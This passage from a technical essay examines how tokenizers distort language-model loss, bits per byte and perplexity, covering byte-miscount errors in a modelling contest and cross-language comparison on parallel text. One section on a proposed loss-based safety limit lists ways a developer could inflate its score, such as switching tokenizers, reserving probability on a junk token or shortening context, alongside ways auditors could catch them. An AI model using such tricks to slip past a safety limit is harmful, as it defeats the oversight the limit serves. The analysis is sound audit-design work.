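They prove that no metric has all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions. Suppose that untrained models A and B have different tokenizers and that the text follows A's predictions. A third model is a copy of B that uses A's tokenizer but gives every text the same probability as B does. By the first property, A scores better than the copy. By the second, the copy scores the same as B. So A scores better than B, which contradicts the third property. The copy may need to be more flexible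 than any particular network, so the theorem covers metrics meant to work for all possible models.

Each metric gives up something different:

| Metric | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row measures how far a model has moved from its tokenizer's starting point. A related metric, the unigram-normalized loss, compares the model with a simple baseline that knows only how often each token occurs:

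$$\text{unigram-normalized loss} = \frac{b}{n} \times (\text{bits per byte of the model} - \text{bits per byte of the baseline})$$

Tao and colleagues used unigram-normalized loss in 2024 to work out how large a vocabulary should be, and defended it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed the data and found that the correlation came from pooling models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both metrics. With the effect of size removed, the correlation fell to 0.057. At a given model size, unigram-normalized loss is lowest for vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, while bits per character is always lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens.

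### Bits per byte and correct answers

Most people who compare language models care more about what the models can do than about code length. To check how the two relate, Schaeffer and Koyejo used models published with TokEval, which share one network design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers. They measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the reference answers, and compared it with the model's benchmark score. If lower bits per byte meant better performance, the correlations would be strongly negative.

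| Benchmark | Correlation | Strongest correlation possible given the noise |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The third column accounts for variation in scores between repeated runs of the same training. This variation weakens the correlations but cannot explain why they are so low.

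However, these models have about a billion parameters each and were trained on the same documents, so they differ far less than models from different developers. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a study of released models, which vary widely in size and training data, where bits per character does track benchmark scores. Code length may well separate a strong model from a weak one when the gap is large, but a small gap due to the tokenizer reveals little about the models' answers.

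One reason is that code length includes things that a multiple-choice score ignores. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ the text of the correct answer, $c^*$ the correct option, $F$ the event that the model's response is one of the options offered, and $Y$ the option it gives. The surprisal of the correct answer splits exactly into three terms:

$$-\log_2 P(y^* \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log_2 P(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\log_2 P(Y = c^* \mid F, x)}_{\text{decision}} \; \underbrace{-\log_2 P(y^* \mid Y = c^*, F, x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

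The format term is the loss for giving one of the options at all, the decision term is the loss for choosing the right one, and the rendering term is the loss for using this exact wording. One question in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron.

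Suppose a model gives "breathing mask" a probability of 1/64 and the other three a total of 1/64, spread evenly. The four add up to 1/32, so the format term is 5 bits. The correct answer has half of that total, so the decision term is 1 bit. The rendering term is zero because each option has only one wording. A second model gives "breathing mask" 1/16 and the others a total of 1/16, which makes the format term 3 bits and the decision term 1 bit. Its code is a third shorter (4 bits against 6), yet both models pick the same answer with the same confidence relative to the alternatives. (The probabilities are invented.)

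Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these terms in 49 trained models, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored each benchmark once on the letter of the option and once on its text, for two collections of models, which makes sixteen tests. In all sixteen, the format term accounted for more of the difference in code length between tokenizers than the decision term did. The eight tests on option letters are weak evidence, because the models were guessing and their decision terms could hardly vary. In the more informative tests on answer text, the decision term rose by only 0.03 to 0.46 bits for each extra bit of code length.

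The largest figure comes from HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the right ending for a passage. People wrote the correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that predicts human writing better has an advantage even without the passage.

On some benchmarks, the decision term also correlates more strongly with accuracy than the whole code length does. Across the 24 TokEval tokenizers in this analysis, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on ARC-Easy, against −0.37 for the whole code length. On HellaSwag, the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they differed little.

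Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenizers, objected in October 2026 that researchers should measure bits per byte on text held back from the training mixture rather than on benchmark text. Limisiewicz argued that this measure is "a good early signal" of performance and allows comparison across tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo's own data partly support this. Across the same tokenizers, bits per byte has a rank correlation with the GSM8K score of −0.65 when measured on held-out text, compared with −0.22 when measured on GSM8K's own text.

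They answer that the result depends on the choice of text. Tokenizers that produced *longer* codes on multilingual text tended to score higher on BLiMP and MBPP. When two tokenizers had nearly equal GSM8K scores, held-out bits per byte identified the better one in only 61% of cases. The held-out score is therefore somewhat useful as a rough forecast, at least for GSM8K, but it is a poor way to decide between tokenizers whose results are close.

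### Segmentations that the score leaves out

All these scores have a small error in the numerator because they count only one way of splitting the text into tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing *a*, *ab*, *b*, *c*, *ca* and *cab*. The word *cab* can then be one token, *c* + *ab*, *ca* + *b*, or three single letters. Its full probability is the sum over all four, but evaluators score only the canonical segmentation.

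Scoring only the canonical segmentation can overstate a string's surprisal but never understate it. If the canonical segmentation has a probability of 0.24 and the others add up to 0.01, this method gives 2.06 bits instead of 2. The canonical probabilities of all possible strings can therefore add up to less than one, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

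Computing the full sum is impractical for long texts because the number of segmentations grows exponentially with length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample of segmentations.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, found that including other segmentations lowered per-word perplexity by up to 1.9% on English scientific papers and 0.9% on German web text. A 1.9% reduction is only about 0.03 bits per word.

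Chirkova and colleagues applied a different sampling method to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, the multilingual model. They measured how far the usual method overstates bits per character:

| Text | GPT-2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| English news | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.45% | – |
| Twitter posts | 1.56% | 1.32% |
| Transcribed speeches | 1.99% | 0.23% |
| French | – | 0.10% |
| Chinese | – | 0.46% |
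| Urdu | – | 1.00% |
| Basque | – | 1.31% |

The error is usually below 0.5%. It tends to be larger for text unlike the training data and for long, rare words, which can be split in more plausible ways. For about 90% of the words in English Wikipedia, the sampling method gave the canonical segmentation a probability above 99.9%.

The error does not necessarily cancel when two models are scored on the same text. On the transcribed speeches, it is almost 2% for one model and 0.2% for the other. Both models are small and several years old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. However, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* also found that three later models put most of the probability on canonical segmentations. A 2% error could not reverse a 10% gap like the one in Telugu, but it could matter in a contest like Parameter Golf, where a single technique rarely improved the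 score by more than 1%.

### When the byte count is wrong

Bits per byte also depends on an accurate byte count. Evaluation programs often add up entries from a table of how many bytes each token stands for, instead of measuring the original text, so an error in the table can make the score wrong. According to the contest documentation, in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, miscounting bytes per token could lead to disqualification.

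One Parameter Golf entry claimed 0.9485 bits per byte, when the baseline was 1.2244 and other strong entries were above 1.05. It used Scylla, a tokenizer with 998 tokens that another participant had built. A participant called andrewbaggio1, in *Non-record: Scylla Tokenizer Byte Accounting Audit*, found that the table listed 27 single-byte tokens as three bytes each. The auditor corrected these entries, prepared the test text again from the original documents and reran the entry's code:

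| | Original run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.928 | 1.916 |
| Implied bytes per token | 2.93 | 2.45 |
| Bits per byte | 0.9491 | 1.1289 |

Multiplying the original run's bytes per token by its number of tokens gives a test text of about 183 million bytes, but the actual text has 151,080,891. The model predicted its tokens about equally well in both runs, and its apparent lead disappeared once the extra bytes were no longer counted.

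The 27 entries do not explain all of this, since andrewbaggio1 estimates that they improved the score by only about 4%. *Using Scylla*, the documentation for a corrected version of the tokenizer, describes two broader faults. The table gave each token a fixed byte count, although in this tokenizer the count can depend on neighbouring tokens. The text recovered from the tokens also differed from the official test text. Even the corrected run implies about 153 million bytes, so 1.1289 may still be slightly too low.

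In late April 2026, several participants objected when OpenAI's organisers prepared a leaderboard update that included the entry. The organiser cocohearts checked again and merged the update on April 26 with a change labelled "Remove invalid Scylla record" (*Update README leaderboard with recent record submissions*, 2026). Paudel and Sheshappanavar's later study found no verified score below 1.0, which is consistent with the removal.

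The faulty table came from an earlier Scylla entry that its author had already withdrawn. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a wider pattern in which participants' coding agents copied invalid methods from entries with unusually good scores.

Some other impossible scores came from the numerator. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a history of the contest, describes entries that combined a language model with a classical compression method that predicts single bytes. These entries converted the probability $p$ of an $n$-byte token into $p^{1/n}$ for each of its bytes. A four-byte token with a probability of 1/16 then contributes 1/2 to each byte. Three such tokens that start with different bytes would give those starting bytes a total probability of 1.5. Probabilities that add up to more than one don't correspond to any decodable code, so the score is meaningless.

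The calculation that explained the Telugu reversal can expose some of these errors. During the dispute, a participant called dexhunter recommended dividing each entry's loss per token by its bits per byte to get the bytes per token. The contest's standard tokenizer with 8,192 tokens should give about 3.73, and entries with a known double-counting error gave about 4.39. This test requires a trusted value to compare against, and a new tokenizer like Scylla has none. For the corrected version of Scylla, its developers instead counted the bytes in the original text, in the table and in the text decoded from the tokens, and got 151,080,891 each time.

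## Pretraining loss as a shared safety limit

The Parameter Golf contest ranked small models by how well they predicted text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this kind of score to help decide when developers of the most capable models should pause. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their base models by perplexity and use the results in shared safety standards. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages turn it into an assistant.

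Kaplan (2026) summarizes the mechanism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Each developer would adopt "common limits" that combine loss with other measurements, and would commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. This is still only a proposal. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) points out that the post announces no signed agreement and no threshold that the industry has adopted.

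One argument for limiting loss rather than computing power is that a limit on computing power misses improvements in method. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better pretraining lowers the loss whether it comes from more computing power or from a better method.

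### The published figures

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is another name for loss per token, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart to use natural logarithms, so the unit is nats. Aubard and Faisal give these approximate values (the perplexities follow from them):

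| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A later model, unnamed | 0.76 | 2.14 |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

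Pachocki also discusses an extrapolated range of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what capabilities might appear there. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. If developers set a limit in this region, a difference of a few hundredths of a nat could determine whether a model is allowed.

### The change of tokenizer at GPT-4o

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to o200k, which has twice the vocabulary.

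Suppose the old tokenizer cuts some code into 1,000 tokens, and a model's loss is 0.90 nats per token, or 900 nats in total. Suppose also that the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens and that the total surprisal stays the same. Then

$$\frac{900}{950} = 0.947$$

The model's predictions are no worse, but its score has risen by 0.047. The slow trend takes more than two years to lower the score by that much.

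In the published figures, the loss hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from 0.91 to 0.904. If o200k really does produce 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, then GPT-4o's score per *old* token would be 0.859, and most of its improvement is missing from the curve. The years before 2026 would look too flat, and the later fall would look more sudden by comparison. (If o200k produces more tokens on this code, the error goes the other way.)

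By a rough calculation, this could reduce the acceleration from about sevenfold to about fourfold. The slow stretch lasted about three and a half years, so its total fall was about 0.077. Adding the hidden 0.045 raises the yearly rate to 0.035. Counting in old tokens also lowers the fast rate from 0.156 to 0.148.

To remove it completely, o200k would have to cut the code into about a third fewer tokens, which is implausible. When Schaeffer and Koyejo enlarged an English vocabulary from 24,114 tokens to about a million, the average token became only 13% longer. The steep part of the curve also doesn't coincide with the change, because it begins almost two years after GPT-4o. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* lists o200k as the tokenizer of the GPT-5 models too.

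It is unclear whether OpenAI made the correction. Pachocki treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which is normally an average per token, and Raschka doesn't mention any adjustment when he explains the chart. Mowshowitz raises the concern but doesn't resolve it. OpenAI could resolve it by publishing how many tokens each tokenizer produces on the test code.

Other explanations of the bend don't involve tokenizers. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

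Puzzlingly, two indexes of general capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### OpenAI's curve beside Anthropic's

Kaplan's reply of 4 December included Anthropic's own loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that the two curves can be compared only by shape, not by height, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

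Playcode's measurements illustrate how much the units can differ. They cover one TypeScript file of 2,888 characters, so the exact ratios would be different for other code. The last column assumes that every model gives the file the same total surprisal, a value chosen so that GPT-5's score is 0.70.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 681 | 0.70 |
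| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 0.60 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 0.53 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 0.40 |

If all four developers agreed not to go below 0.70 nats per token, and their models predicted the file equally well, OpenAI's model would have just reached the limit and the others would be well past it. To comply, a model with the newest Claude tokenizer would need a total surprisal at least 73% higher than OpenAI's. The limit would penalize developers whose tokenizers produce many short tokens and encourage them to switch tokenizers.

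Even the slopes depend on the unit. With these token counts, an improvement of 0.156 a year with OpenAI's tokenizer would appear as 0.090 with the newest Claude tokenizer. Percentage changes avoid that problem, but they still depend on the test text. Some surprisal is unavoidable in any text, because nobody could predict every name or comment in a program. Pachocki does not know how low the loss on OpenAI's code can go, so a 10% fall may be easier or harder to achieve there than on Anthropic's code.

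Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models of the same family, where the relative path of the scores matters most. These comparisons work only if the tokenizer stays the same or the developer corrects for changes to it. The newest Claude tokenizer splits Playcode's file into 31% more tokens than the older one, which would lower the loss per token by 24% if total surprisal stayed the same. Without a correction, that drop would look like sudden progress on Anthropic's curve.

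### How a developer could adjust the number

Kaplan has three objections to a limit based on loss. Two concern reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns from rewards. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

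The third objection is that developers can change the loss figure. A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), mentions two ways to do so, through the training set-up and the evaluation format.

A developer close to a limit would gain by making its score look high, whereas participants in Parameter Golf gained by making theirs look low. The developer could raise its score by changing the tokenizer. A tokenizer that needs 5% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.70 to 0.737, enough to offset almost three months of progress at the faster rate.

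Measuring loss per byte prevents that workaround but not others. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test text containing a Z, yet it can be arbitrarily capable.

In a subtler version, a base model could always give 5% of its probability to a junk token that never occurs in real text. This would shrink all its other probabilities to 95% of what they were, adding $-\ln 0.95 = 0.051$ nats to the loss on each token. The relative probabilities of real tokens would not change, and the developer could block the junk token when the model is in use. The loss would rise by about as much as four months of progress lowers it, and bits per byte would rise by the same percentage.

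An auditor who can see all the probabilities would notice this trick quickly. Changes to the order of training would be harder to judge. A developer could hold some code back from pretraining and train on it later, so that the base model has a higher loss but the finished model has learned just as much. The developer might have good technical reasons for doing this.

The format of the evaluation can also change the score. In Parameter Golf, giving the same model more context for each token lowered its score by 0.032 bits per byte. A developer that wanted a higher score could give the model less context by cutting the test text into short, separate blocks, or by removing file names or other clues that precede the code.

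### Loss on a common scale

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, already compares how well models from different developers predict text, controlling for their tokenizers. Taylor and McCoy found that Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses for any one token.

Correcting for the tokenizer can be simple. An evaluator can divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes, or by the number of tokens $n_{\text{ref}}$ that one agreed reference tokenizer produces:

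$$\text{normalized loss} = \text{loss per token} \times \frac{n}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

With the GPT-5 tokenizer as the reference, the newest Claude tokenizer's 0.405 on Playcode's file becomes 0.405 × 1,178/681, which is again 0.70. For a given text, the two methods differ only by a constant factor, so they rank models in the same order.

In a study at the research group Aether, Ivanov used normalized losses to estimate how much a limit could slow AI progress. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The post calls the normalized log-perplexity "tokenizer-independent" but doesn't explain the normalization method, which is in the published code.

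Ivanov then fitted a linear formula to the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

$$\text{index score} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{normalized log-perplexity} + \gamma \times \text{release date}$$

The formula explains 90% of the variance. Its last coefficient, $\gamma$, is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so $\gamma$ is 52% of the overall rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

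If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. These models came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would presumably put more effort into everything else, which could raise the 52%. The choice between web text, code and miscellaneous data hardly affected the estimate, which is useful for designing a limit. This also weakens Ord's objection that OpenAI's curve mainly reflects a growing emphasis on code in training. Scores on individual datasets did not always agree so well, so a limit should not depend on one small sample.

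### What a comparable limit would have to specify

All developers would need to score their models on the same text, and none of them should have trained on it. OpenAI's private code is unsuitable because outsiders cannot get it, and OpenAI's models may have learned the company's habits from other parts of the code. Publishing a test text would let everyone check the scores, but the text could then leak into training data. An independent auditor could instead keep the text private and replace it regularly, scoring older models on each new version so that results stay comparable over time. The text should also be varied. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured models on 585 kinds of text because a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on another.

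Bits per byte is the natural unit for the limit. It is only partly neutral between tokenizers, but it would remove the 73% discrepancy in Playcode's example.

The auditor should count the bytes in the original file after standardizing its Unicode form and line endings. Windows line endings take two bytes and Unix ones take one, and the difference adds up in code. The faulty table in Parameter Golf overstated the size of the text by about 21%. An undercount that raised a score of 0.70 by the same percentage would equal almost a year of progress at the recent rate. The evaluation must also cover the whole file. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis*, the documentation for an open tool that compares models on raw text, specifies that every byte counts towards the score.

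Developers would have to agree on the context, meaning how much text a model sees before each scored passage and what that text contains. They should set the amount in bytes rather than tokens.

In tests by Chirkova and colleagues, scoring only the canonical segmentation overstated surprisal by up to 2%, which is equivalent to about a month at a loss of 0.70. A developer could make this error much larger by training a model on text segmented in randomly varied ways. The model would spread probability over many segmentations, so the canonical one would receive less and the official score would rise, even if the full probability of the text stayed the same. To detect this, an auditor could sample other segmentations and check how much probability the official score leaves out.

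## Comparing languages on the same content

A shared limit on loss would at least score every model on the same file. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model predicts Khmer as well as English needs parallel text, in which the two versions usually differ in length. Suppose that one message costs a model exactly 120 bits in each of three languages. The counts in the first four rows are invented, and the scores follow from them:

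| | English | Chinese | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (bits) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Characters | 120 | 36 | 130 |
| Bytes | 120 | 108 | 390 |
| Tokens | 27 | 30 | 180 |
| Bits per byte | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Bits per character | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 21.8 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

The model predicts the message equally well in all three languages, but each of the last three rows gives the languages different scores. By bits per byte, Khmer looks much better than English, and Chinese looks slightly worse. Bits per character gives the same order, but Khmer's lead over English shrinks to 8%, and Chinese looks more than three times as bad as English. Perplexity makes Chinese look better than English and Khmer look almost perfectly predictable.

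As with the Japanese greeting, more tokens mean a lower perplexity. Many of the 180 Khmer tokens are fragments of a character, and some add almost nothing to the total loss. Every Khmer letter begins with the byte E1, followed by 9E or 9F, so once a text is clearly in Khmer, a model can easily predict the start of each letter.

### Fifty models in ten languages

In *Apples to Apples*, Yang and colleagues tested how closely real scores follow these counts. They used 50 small models with GPT-2's design, each trained on one language. Each of the ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish) had five models with different vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. All the models learned from translations of the same 2.3 million sentences, mostly film and television subtitles, so no language had more training content than another.

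They scored the models on the FLORES sentences and compared each score with the count in its denominator:

| Score | Divided by | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the scores rank exactly by text length, with the longest text scoring best. Chinese, which has the shortest text, came last by both bytes and characters. Ranking the models by perplexity mostly put them in order of vocabulary size, smallest first, whatever the language.

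Some negative correlation is expected because a ratio tends to fall as its denominator grows, so the figures don't show that models predict longer texts better. The languages differ so much more in length than in total surprisal that length almost completely determines their order.

Mean reciprocal rank has the same problem, even though its formula does not include probabilities. It gives a model 1 point when the actual next token was its top guess, 1/2 for its second, 1/3 for its third, and so on, then averages over the tokens. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong tokens that can outrank the right one. Higher scores are better, and the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the token count. Six larger models, trained on about 20 times as much text in Arabic, Chinese and English, showed the same biases.

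GPT-2 itself gives the starkest example, because OpenAI trained it on English. Yang and colleagues scored it on FLORES in four languages and gave it a grammar test, in which it had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one and guessing would earn 50%. (The token counts below follow from the other two rows of scores.)

| | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.8 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
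| Total surprisal per sentence (nats) | 99 | 278 | 249 | 251 |
| Tokens per sentence, about | 25 | 80 | 110 | 100 |
| Grammar test | 97% | 54% | 43% | 50% |

GPT-2's perplexity on the Russian sentences is one-fifth of its perplexity on the English ones, even though its total surprisal is two and a half times as high in Russian and it scores below chance on the Russian grammar test.

The multilingual model BLOOM produced a similar result. English made up 31.3% of its training data and Chinese 18.3%, while the listed share of Russian is zero. Yet of the four languages tested, Russian had the best perplexity, and Chinese had the worst bits per byte and bits per character. Only total surprisal ranked the languages in the order of their training data, although the shares are far enough apart that this should be easy.

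### Total surprisal on parallel text

Yang and colleagues recommend leaving total surprisal undivided and comparing it on parallel text. Let $S_{i\ell}$ be the total surprisal of the version of item $i$ in language $\ell$, where an item can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. The score for the language is

$$S_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{m} S_{i\ell}$$

Every language has the same $m$ items, so dividing by $m$ would rescale the scores without changing their order. In the invented example, this score is 120 bits in all three cases.

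The idea predates current models. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, compared 21 languages on the proceedings of the European Parliament and divided every total by the length of the *English* version:

$$\text{bits per English character} = \frac{S_\ell}{c_{\text{en}}}$$

They explained the choice of a common denominator with the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch*, which sound alike. If a model needs 12 bits for each word (an invented figure), Czech scores 4 bits per character and German 2, only because German spells the last sound with four letters. The words tie when both totals are divided by the same number of characters. The common denominator also reversed a real result. French looked easier to predict than English, at 0.78 bits per character against 0.85. Measured per English character, French rose to 0.92,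 above English, because the French text is about a fifth longer.

Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the comparison to 62 languages with translations of the Bible. To cope with collections in which some translations are missing, they replaced the plain sum with a statistical model:

$$S_{i\ell} = n_i \times e^{d_\ell} \times e^{\varepsilon_{i\ell}}$$

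Here $n_i$ is the amount of information in item $i$, $d_\ell$ is the difficulty of language $\ell$, and $\varepsilon_{i\ell}$ is random variation in the translator's wording. The fit estimates all the $n_i$ and $d_\ell$ together, so a language does not look easy just because its hardest sentences are missing. An increase of 0.05 in $d_\ell$ means about 5% more bits for the same content.

In 2024, Tsvetkov and Kipnis turned the totals into a ratio called Information Parity:

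$$\text{Information Parity} = \frac{S_{\text{en}}}{S_\ell}$$

A value of 1 means that the model uses as many bits for the text in that language as for the English text. For GPT-2 and Russian it is 99/249, or 0.40. The ratio is easy to read, but it can rise just because a model gets worse at English. If a model's English total goes from 100 to 110 while its Swahili total stays at 200, its parity for Swahili rises from 0.50 to 0.55. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which studies models adapted to a single language, avoids this problem by taking the English total from one fixed reference model. The problem can also affect *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), which uses Information Parity to compare models from Chinese and Western developers. It uses English as the reference on the grounds that all the models are good at it, but a model with slightly weaker English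 would score higher in every other language.

In the 50-model experiment, total surprisal did not correlate significantly with the number of characters (−0.38), bytes (0.14) or tokens (−0.19). This is weaker evidence against a bias than it seems, because characters and bytes vary only between languages. That leaves ten data points, too few for a rank correlation below about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.38 runs from about −0.8 to +0.35, so the bias could be moderate or even strong. The token correlation uses all 50 models, but they come from only ten languages.

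Yang and colleagues argue that ten languages were enough to reveal the biases of the other scores. But those biases appeared as correlations that were all above 0.8 in absolute value, and a sample of ten languages can easily miss a correlation of 0.4.

The ten languages also leave out the extremes of word structure. According to *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), the report of a research workshop, Finnish and Turkish are close to the world average in how many endings their words take, although researchers often treat them as the hard cases because of those endings. Languages whose words take many more, such as Inuktitut, often have very little text to train or test on.

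Even without a denominator, the tokenizer still affects the predictions themselves. Mielke and colleagues trained some models on single characters and others on byte-pair tokens. German was the hardest language for both, but almost all the other languages changed rank, and the differences between languages were larger with characters. A ranking by total surprisal therefore depends on how the models split text.

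Rankings by total surprisal also depend on the text. In *Apples to Apples*, they varied more between the three test sets than rankings by the other scores. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, since the other scores are stable mainly because a language's script and a model's vocabulary stay the same across texts. That is a fair defence of total surprisal, but the variation means that an evaluator who reports a ranking from FLORES alone doesn't know how it would change on fiction or conversation.

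### Whether translations carry equal information

The method assumes that a text and its translation contain the same amount of information. Mielke and colleagues list reasons why a translator might add or drop some, including helpfulness, sloppiness, showing off and allowing for what readers already know. Grammar can also require a translator to add information. English nearly always marks whether a noun is singular or plural, but lets speakers leave out whether they saw an event or only heard about it. Some languages require the second distinction, so a translator from English has to supply it. If two forms are equally likely in context, the choice adds one bit. If the context makes the right form clear, the choice adds almost nothing to a good model's total, but can add a bit or more to a poor model's.

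A higher total can therefore mean that the text carries more information or that the model predicts it badly. Cotterell and colleagues found higher totals in languages with many word endings and explicitly left the cause open. Their figures for Finnish, in bits per English character, still narrow it down:

| Model | English | Finnish | Finnish relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, based on counts of short sequences | 1.10 | 1.18 | +7% |
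| Neural network | 0.85 | 1.05 | +24% |
| Neural network, endings removed from the text | 0.83 | 0.79 | −5% |

The first two rows use the same sentences, so any extra information in Finnish is the same in both. The neural network saved 0.25 bits in English but only 0.13 in Finnish. At least part of one of these gaps must therefore come from the models.

The last row links the gap to the endings but doesn't show whether the endings are informative or the models just predicted them badly. A year later, with better-tuned neural networks, Mielke and colleagues found that Finnish was much easier to predict and that the link between endings and difficulty was no longer significant. This suggests that much of the original gap came from bad prediction.

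*A large quantitative analysis of written language*, which challenges the idea that all languages are equally complex, describes a similar difficulty with human readers. Native speakers of many languages could each predict a version of the same text in their own language, but differences in their success would reveal differences between the languages only if all the speakers were equally proficient. Conversely, differences in a model's total surprisal reveal how well it has learned each language only if the languages are equally demanding.

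Linguists have long disagreed about whether all languages are equally complex. A popular argument that they are is that languages with complicated words tend to have simpler sentence structure, so total complexity should be the same. *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages* proves that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose three languages have word complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and sentence-structure complexities of 6, 4 and 2. The two measures are perfectly negatively correlated, but the totals are 7, 6 and 5.

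Yang and colleagues accept that total surprisal may mix a model's skill with the information density of the language. They consider this less serious than the biases of the other scores because it comes from the language, not from an engineer's choice of encoding or vocabulary. That is a good reason for a linguist, but for someone judging a model, a property of the language is as much a confounder as a byte count. It is more tolerable because its effect is probably smaller. In the Parliament data, the neural network's totals ranged from 0.85 for English to 1.09 for Hungarian, a spread of 28% that includes the models' own failings. Byte premiums alone differ by a factor of more than four.

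### Translated and original text

FLORES consists of original English text and its translations into every other language in the dataset, and translators tend to write more simply and conventionally than people writing from scratch. Cotterell and colleagues warned that this might make the other languages look easier than they are.

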